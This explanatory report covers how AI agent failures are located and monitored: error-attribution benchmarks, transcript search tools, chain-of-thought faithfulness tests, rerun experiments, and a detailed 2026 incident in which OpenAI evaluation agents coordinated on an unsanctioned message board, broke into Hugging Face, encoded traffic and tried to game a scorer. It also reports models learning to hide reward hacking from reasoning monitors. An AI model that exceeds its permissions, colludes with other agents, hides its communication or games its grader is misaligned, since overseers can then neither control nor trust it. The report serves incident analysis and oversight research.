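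Simple guesses, such as always picking the middle step, are a useful check on any score for locating errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of each step in TRAIL's traces. The model came within two steps of the labelled error in 18% of traces but never identified the exact step, and it did worse than guessing the middle step. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so this is weak evidence about newer ones.

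Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on Traverse, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. None found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. The researchers then trained a much smaller, 4-billion-parameter model on labelled runs, and it located mistakes better than the leading models did. It also worked on scientific tasks left out of its training. This suggests that a team with a few hundred labelled failures might do better to train a small specialised model than to pay for a larger general one.

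Real investigations are probably harder than the benchmarks. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labelled 2,790 runs and found at least one error in 67.7% of them, but kept only 1,000 for its benchmark. The excluded runs included some with missing records, incomplete tool outputs or errors that nobody could verify. A shop has to investigate a complaint even when the trace is incomplete. Benchmark builders can also plant errors deliberately, so that they know where each error is. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a successor to Who&When with 12,326 runs made this way, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

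### Why failures appear after they begin

In the coffee machine run, the first step with a visible effect was the refund, two steps after the mistake. The refund tool did what the agent asked. The policy check also worked, but it checked the wrong order, which made the mistake look more legitimate.

Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 agent mistakes into new faults and consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were the largest group, but only 35% of them were new faults, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. An engineer who counts failed commands will therefore mostly count the consequences of earlier mistakes.

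Agents are also more likely to make a mistake right after making one. In software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Agents may be building on their own errors, though a hard task can also produce several mistakes independently. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two areas, the final step looked correct, so an investigator who read only that step would have seen no sign of trouble.

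The best way to find where a mistake began is usually to trace the information backwards. The $250 payment used an order number from step 3, which got it from step 2. Step 2 used the list from step 1, and that list was accurate, so the mistake was made in step 2. Investigators can trace a mistake this way only if the shop recorded the tool inputs and results.

About 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. If an investigator names one step as the origin of such a failure, the choice will be more or less arbitrary.

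### Searching and grouping thousands of transcripts

One transcript can show that the agent confused two orders, but not whether it does so often. Transcript-analysis tools let an investigator ask the same question about every run in a collection. They resemble the online evaluation described earlier, except that the investigator usually starts without a fixed standard and refines the question while reading.

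Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, lets an investigator describe a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the agent refunds an item the customer didn't complain about". A language model reads each transcript and returns the passages that seem to match. Docent can then group similar matches, which helps when the investigator doesn't yet know what kinds of mistake to expect. Inspect Scout, a companion to the Inspect evaluation framework, runs "scanners" over every transcript and produces a table of results. Each scanner is either a fixed pattern or a question for a language model. Investigators can compare a scanner's results with human labels before trusting it.

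Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used Docent to examine transcripts for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covered 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. The transcripts showed two behaviors that a customer could not have learned about from the agents' success rates alone. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

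Keyword searches take less compute but miss a lot here too. When Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions, a pattern search missed 77% of the ones they eventually identified. Language models also make errors when searching, as any judge model does, so the passages they return are places to start reading.

Groups can also suggest causes that aren't there. Suppose the shop finds 30 wrong refunds, and the more expensive item came first in the order list in 18 of them, or 60%. If the more expensive item also comes first in 60% of all accounts with two orders, the wrong refunds are no different from the rest in this respect. The investigator needs the same figure for the correct refunds before suspecting the list.

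### What "the agent's reasoning" can mean

Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. An investigator may find that text in the trace, or something quite different.

| What the trace holds | Where it came from | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | The model wrote it before acting | Check which facts and options it mentions |
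| Provider's summary | Another process shortened the original | Get the gist, without knowing what it left out |
| Hidden reasoning | The model wrote it, but the provider withholds it | At most, see how many tokens it took |
| Later reconstruction | Another model read the transcript and wrote an explanation | Treat it as a theory to test |

In the coffee machine run, the full text might read: "Two orders. The first is a coffee machine. The customer says it arrived broken, so I'll refund the first order." The provider's summary might be "Identified the damaged item and prepared the refund." This summary is accurate, but it omits the one detail that would help, which is that the model seems to have chosen the first order without comparing the two.

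In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues count reasoning as recorded only if the agent explicitly exposed it during the run, which excludes later reconstructions. A reconstruction can still sound convincing, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any outcome it already knows. Rahman and colleagues used this ability to make training data for their small model. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct label for every step, had it explain the labels, and discarded any explanation whose verdict differed from the label. This was sensible because people had already established the verdicts. An engineer who tells a model that the agent chose the wrong order and asks why gets an explanation made in much the same way, but has no established answer to check it against.

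The same caution applies to any explanation the agent gives afterward. If the shop sends the agent a new message asking why it refunded the coffee machine, the model reads the conversation and writes an answer. Unless the original reasoning is still in that conversation, the model has no more access to it than any other model would.

### Testing reasoning with a planted hint

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Nobody can check this just by reading the text, so researchers test it by controlling whether a particular influence is present.

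The shop could run 100 test requests with and without a note in the order record suggesting a refund for the coffee machine. Suppose the agent refunds the coffee machine in 10 cases without the note and in 50 with it. The note then accounts for roughly 40 of the 50 refunds. Suppose also that the note appears in the agent's reasoning in only 20 of those 50 cases. Even if the agent would have made the same mistake anyway in 10 of the other 30, the note influenced about 20 choices without appearing in the reasoning.

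Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six types of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and others were more troubling, such as an answer the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

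Researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to take the reward in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These models are now old, and multiple-choice hints are a special case because a model can copy the hinted answer without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that took several steps of work to exploit, and the models nearly always wrote that work down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning text that merely justifies an answer from text the model needs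 to reach it, and found that the second kind is much harder for models to falsify.

Later in 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, extended the tests beyond hints. Guan, Wang and colleagues tested how well a second model could predict various properties of an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. Most of the leading models they tested were fairly easy to monitor this way, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning generally made it easier. Reading the reasoning worked considerably better than reading only actions and answers.

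That finding may not hold for newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. The statement is more credible because a company has little to gain from saying this about its own product. A team therefore can't assume that a measurement from one model applies to its successor. If the shop moves the refund agent to a new model, it should repeat the 100-request test before relying on that model's reasoning.

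### How much weight the reasoning deserves

The best reason to read the chain of thought is that it often contains information that no other record does. If the agent wrote "the customer is angry, so I'll refund the larger amount", the engineer has a specific idea to investigate, which might have taken days to find by trial and error. On long tasks, the model also has to keep track of its plan, and much of that plan ends up in the chain of thought.

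An agent's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its action. In the hint experiments, most of the reasoning that omitted the hint looked ordinary, and an investigator who concluded from it that the hint played no part would usually be wrong. A mention of a bad motive is therefore a strong lead, but investigators can't rule out a bad motive just because the reasoning doesn't mention one.

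Training can make an agent's written reasoning a less reliable guide to why it acted. As Sanayei and colleagues point out, models trained against a monitor that reads their reasoning can learn to hide evidence of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly). If a team punishes suspicious reasoning during training, the model may therefore stop writing it down but continue to reward hack.

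Even when an agent's reasoning text faithfully reports how it chose an action, the text may not reveal a mistake, because the agent may not have noticed it. Rahman and colleagues used judge models to review the runs in their study, and by that measure the agent never acknowledged its first mistake in 38.5% of cases. When there was no error message, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In the coffee machine run, the text may describe exactly how the model reached its choice without expressing any doubt, so the investigator has to compare the text with the order list to find the mistake.

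### Rerunning from a saved step

To find out what caused the choice, the shop can return to the moment just before it, change one thing and see whether the agent chooses differently. Suppose the engineer suspects that the agent favours whichever order comes first. The test would go like this:

1. Load the saved conversation up to the model call at step 2, including the system prompt and the order list.
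2. Replace the refund tool with a stand-in that records the request but pays nothing.
3. Run the model call many times with nothing changed, and count how often the agent picks the coffee machine.
4. Swap the two orders in the list, leave everything else alone, and run it the same number of times.
5. Compare the two counts.

Without the unchanged reruns, the engineer can't tell whether the swap made any difference, because the original mistake may have been a rare accident or something the agent does most of the time. The model version and sampling settings must also stay the same, which may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

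This method can also test the agent's stated reasoning. Suppose the agent wrote that it chose the coffee machine because the customer had called the broken item a "machine". The engineer can change that word to "appliance" and rerun the call several times. If the agent picks the coffee machine just as often, the word probably wasn't the reason. If the full chain of thought is available and the software allows it, the engineer can also edit the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cutting the text short or inserting mistakes. When the answer stayed the same, the model had evidently not depended on the text. This happened much more often on some tasks than on others.

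Although the decisive step is defined by what would have happened after a correction, researchers use replay less often than one might expect. Who&When's labels rest on expert judgement, and Liao and colleagues' method has a model predict the repaired run rather than carry it out. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues did label failed runs automatically, using planted faults and reruns with corrected steps. The main obstacle to replay is cost, as Liao and colleagues note about another method based on repeated runs.

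A change early in a run also causes a practical problem, because the agent may then call a tool that it never called in the original run, and the trace has no saved result for that call. The refund agent needs only a few stand-in tools, so the shop can build a small test copy of its order system. For a coding agent, the team would need a copy of all the files as they were at that step.

The engineer should also check that the change altered only what was intended. Deleting a sentence from the system prompt also shortens the prompt and moves other instructions closer to the customer's message. Replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length is a fairer test.

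### How many reruns are enough

Suppose the engineer runs each version 20 times. With the original list, the agent picks the coffee machine 12 times (60%). With the orders swapped, it does so twice (10%). The calculation resembles the earlier comparison of two agent versions, except that these are separate samples:

- Difference: 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, or 50 percentage points.
- Standard error: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 20) ≈ 0.13.
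- 95% confidence interval: 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or roughly 25 to 75 percentage points.

The interval is wide but far from zero, so the sequence of the list almost certainly matters in this conversation. If the engineer had swapped the orders and rerun the call only once, the result would have shown almost nothing, because the agent would have chosen the kettle 40% of the time even if the swap had no effect.

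Rare mistakes need many more reruns. If p₁ is the rate of wrong choices before the change and p₂ the rate after it, the usual approximate formula for the number of reruns of each version is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Wrong choices before the change | Wrong choices after the change | Reruns of each version |
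|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 20% | 10% | 196 |
| 5% | 1% | 282 |

The formula is rough for small numbers, so 20 reruns would be safer than 11 in the first case. Even the last case is affordable for the refund agent, because its 564 model calls would cost about $2 at the invented price of $0.0038 for the call that requests a refund. A coding agent that makes 200 calls averaging 50,000 input tokens uses 10 million input tokens per run, which would cost $20 at the same prices. Rerunning it 564 times from the beginning would cost more than $11,000. Finding the faulty step first reduces this cost, because each rerun can then start at that step and stop as soon as the agent has made its choice.

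Testing many ideas can produce a false result by luck, just as trying many prompts on one test set can. If the engineer tries ten changes that have no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the 95% test, so a promising result should be confirmed with new runs.

Several changes may turn out to matter, and they can depend on one another. Suppose the shop had recently removed the sentence "Check which item the customer says is broken" from the system prompt. The engineer runs all four combinations 200 times each:

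| | Sentence removed | Sentence restored |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine listed first | 60% wrong | 3% wrong |
| Kettle listed first | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |

The sequence of the list makes a difference of 50 percentage points when the sentence is missing but only one point when it is restored, which is too small for 200 reruns to distinguish from chance. Both the missing sentence and the list contributed to the original mistake, so it makes little sense to argue over which was the real cause. The shop can restore the sentence, which is simpler than changing how the lookup tool sorts orders and prevents more mistakes.

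All 800 reruns used one customer's conversation. Another customer might describe the broken item more clearly, or have six orders instead of two. Before releasing the new prompt, the engineer should run the same comparison on the other 29 wrong refunds and on a set of refunds that the agent got right. Ten reruns of each of 60 conversations would be more informative than another 600 reruns of this one. They might also show that the restored sentence makes the agent refuse refunds it used to grant correctly.

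## What monitoring has revealed in practice

Most of the measurements so far come from benchmarks, and companies rarely publish records of agents doing real work. Two studies describe ordinary use, one based on a model provider's logs and the other on interviews and a survey. In July 2026, an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face tested how well monitoring works when something goes badly wrong.

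### Coding sessions and tool calls at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The second comes from its public API, through which other companies' software calls the Claude models. The API covers a much wider range of agents, but the researchers could study only individual tool calls there, of which they randomly sampled 998,481. They couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude label it.

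The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it.

Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.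 The logs can't show whether Anthropic's interpretation is right, because an uninterrupted turn looks the same whether or not the user was watching closely.

When people did interrupt, it was most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which tasks succeeded, so the earlier cautions about judge models apply.

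On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones, which are harder to supervise. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that was still about 8,000 calls in this sample.

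### What Anthropic's logs left out

Claude could read the conversation leading up to each API tool call, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate requests into one agent run. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Some of the riskiest-looking calls seemed to be security tests, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the financial trades agents ordered took place.

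If the refund agent ran on Claude, Anthropic might have a record of a request to refund $250 for a coffee machine. It wouldn't know whether the shop was live or running a test, or whether a manager still had to approve the payment. The shop could answer both questions from its own records. A model provider can observe many agents, but the operator can usually find out more about what one of them did.

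When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The true share of calls with a person involved is therefore probably below 73%. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's system also removes groups of actions that too few customers perform, so an unusual and dangerous use could be missing from the results.

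A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from roughly 235,000 people and extends to April 2026. It uses only interactive Claude Code sessions, so it doesn't fill the gaps in the API data.

### How production teams check their agents

Interviews can show what happens after an agent's log ends. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six running pilots. They also surveyed people who build agents and received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. The study ran from April to November 2025.

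In the survey, 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. For example, one agent that helped engineers investigate faults could write reports but not change the live system.

Human checking was the most common way to evaluate an agent, at 74%, followed by judge models at 52% and fixed rules at 42%. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 74% represents 23 systems, and sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 59% to 90%. The interviews also suggest that human checking is common. Every team that used a judge model combined it with human review, and some had experts read the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

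Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own with expected answers and relied on user feedback, comparisons between live versions, and production monitoring. Coding teams can compile a program and run its tests, but most other teams had no quick automatic check. One team, whose agent helped clinicians get approval from insurers, learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients. A complete trace of such a run would show every step the agent took, but evidence that a step was wrong might not exist until weeks later.

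Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely from their professional networks, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. They present their figures as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They relied on what teams told them and plan to audit deployed systems directly. Both their study and Anthropic's suggest that people were still closely involved in most agents' work at the end of 2025. Neither provides much evidence about long runs by many agents at once, where nobody can check every tenth step.

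### The Hugging Face incident, from May to July 2026

When the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident from outside the company, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents weren't working for customers, so the case can't show how often customers' agents misbehave, but it does show what several organisations recorded and when they understood it.

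The next table combines dates from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 with those in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
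| July 5 | After an outage, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal package server. OpenAI took the server offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the evaluations with a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Agents in the new runs began exchanging unsanctioned messages |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it |
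| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, and responders began stopping the runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were likely responsible and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's discovery came twelve days after the first messages of the new runs and nine days after the break-in began. The June 27 alert had come two weeks before the break-in.

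Fortune (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) report much the same sequence, but both rely on OpenAI's report, so they don't confirm it independently. OpenAI's account of its missed warnings is still fairly credible, because the company had little to gain from publishing it.

### How two sets of records came together

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort through security data and look for related signals. It then used agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, establish the timeline and list the affected credentials. The company says this took hours instead of days.

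Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading models hosted by other companies, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with a language model should therefore test in advance whether the model will process the evidence.

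A stored log may not be readable straight away. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Investigators found the rest after working out how to decode it.

Hugging Face could tell from its records what the intruder did, but not who was running it. OpenAI's July 19 alert concerned its own systems, and at the time OpenAI had nothing connecting that activity with Hugging Face. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved to an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

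Each company held part of the record, and the shared credentials and account name connected the two parts, much as a shared identifier can connect a trace to a payment ledger. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the server name, so it is hard to tell whether comparing records on July 17, when the two companies were already in contact, would have revealed the link sooner.

### What outside investigators learned in six days

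OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk and colleagues report that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had planned only the first visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts.

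The researchers worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' full chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of larger files. After reassembling the fragments, the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files.

The researchers' findings depended heavily on how the transcripts were selected. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't tell how many agents had used the board without joining the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, regardless of what else those agents had done. From these, the researchers established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents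 active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly took part.

They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent run that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, many transcripts had small gaps, so the set held only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board.

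The transcripts were most useful for explaining why the agents acted as they did. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of its target programs have this problem. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents.

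OpenAI's report focuses more on the agents' search for models, datasets and solutions related to their tasks. The two accounts overlap but suggest different remedies. Protecting the answers better would help if the agents were mostly looking for them. But if Wijk and colleagues are right, many agents would have had a reason to attack even then, and removing the impossible tasks would probably help more.

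### What limited the investigation

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget. During their second visit, the researchers found a way to estimate them, mainly by tracing messages between the board and the transcripts. Their timeline is probably good enough to show which day the attack grew, but it may contain small errors, which matter more when two agents acted within minutes of each other.

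The three researchers couldn't read all the transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a while. They also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct seem more reasonable than it was. The researchers merged two categories, attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with logs, because one classifier couldn't reliably tell them apart.

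GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught it. They could have reduced this risk by having an unrelated model repeat part of the work.

People misread the records too. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published account could have included a mistake like that.

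OpenAI also restricted what the investigation covered. The researchers weren't asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, the extent of the security damage, or how the behaviour had developed during training. They couldn't run the main model, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The researchers say that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

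The independent report can therefore explain a good deal about the agents but very little about why OpenAI took until July 20 to link them to Hugging Face. The main source on that delay is OpenAI itself. The researchers estimate that the work used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided. That is roughly $300 per transcript, far more than a company could spend on routine monitoring.

### How long detection took

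Agents also affected organisations other than Hugging Face in 2026. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on June 18, and the company learned of it in August. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 covered breaches dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

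| Case | Began | Detected or disclosed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | June 26 | Alert on June 27, takeover recognised on July 5 | 1 day to the alert, 9 days to recognition |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, detected by Hugging Face | July 11 | Between July 13 and 16 | 2 to 5 days |
| The same intrusion, linked by OpenAI to its own agents | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
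| Access to a Medicare portal | June 18 | August | 44 to 74 days |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | April | Disclosed on July 30 | 91 to 120 days to disclosure |

These delays aren't directly comparable. The Anthropic figure runs until the company's public statement, but the company must have known about the breaches earlier. The dates also don't show whether an alert, a routine review or an affected organisation revealed the Medicare and Anthropic cases. The table necessarily omits undiscovered cases, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

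Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, even though OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face may have been faster because almost any stranger running commands on its production machines was cause for alarm, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to look for security flaws and had to work out which of their actions went too far.

### Four ways monitoring can fail

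A late discovery can have several causes, each with a different remedy. If the shop's manager learns about the coffee machine refund a month late, the shop may never have recorded the inputs to the refund tool. It may have recorded them, but no person or judge model read the transcript. A reviewer may have read it and thought the refund was normal. Or the reviewer may have recognised the mistake on a Friday, but nobody stopped the agent until Monday.

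The following table assigns the 2026 cases to these four kinds of failure as far as the published accounts allow.

| Case | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages during training runs | Recorded but not read in time |
| OpenAI team's observation in late May | Unclear |
| June 27 alert | Read but misjudged |
| July 5 alert | Partly misjudged |
| Transcripts of July 8–13 | Recorded but apparently not read in time |
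| Hugging Face's security signals | Misjudged, according to noze |
| July 19 alert | Possibly acted on too late |
| Medicare, Anthropic and Meta cases | Unclear |

OpenAI had stored most of what the agents did and wrote, so missing records don't seem to explain any of the delays there, although gaps in the transcripts made the later reconstruction harder. Anthropic's API study is a clearer example of missing information, because nobody can look up a link between two requests if the system never recorded it.

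Unread records were a bigger problem. OpenAI had focused its automatic chain-of-thought monitoring on coding agents used inside the company more than on research runs like these. When it searched old training records after the incident, it found that agents had already learned to communicate through improvised channels. In one training run, the more serious kind of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, but a chart of the overall rate would have hidden this because that rate stayed fairly flat. OpenAI said in August that its expanded monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and in October it gave the figure as more than 30 hours. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, on a case whose outcome it already knew.

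The response to the June 27 alert was the clearest misjudgement. The security tool worked, and responders traced the activity to the right evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. The report doesn't explain why. Suspicious network activity may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills, and the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

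On July 5, responders recognised a serious security breach and shut down the server. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the message board was, even though one team had seen agents using it in May and responders had found it again in June. This case doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds, because people had read the records but what they learned hadn't reached those deciding whether to restart the evaluations.

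Hugging Face may have had a milder version of the same problem. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority enough for staff to understand the attack as a whole. The attack took place over a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this hadn't always happened before.

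The July 19 alert is the closest example of a correct judgement followed by a late response. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents obtained credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI. The published timeline doesn't show when the responders understood what was happening, so they may have spent most of those hours investigating rather than waiting to act.

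OpenAI has since set tighter limits for its chain-of-thought monitoring. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the same limits had applied on July 19, the pause would have been due by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents obtained those credentials. Staff would also have needed a quick way to stop every affected run, and in August OpenAI was still building one.
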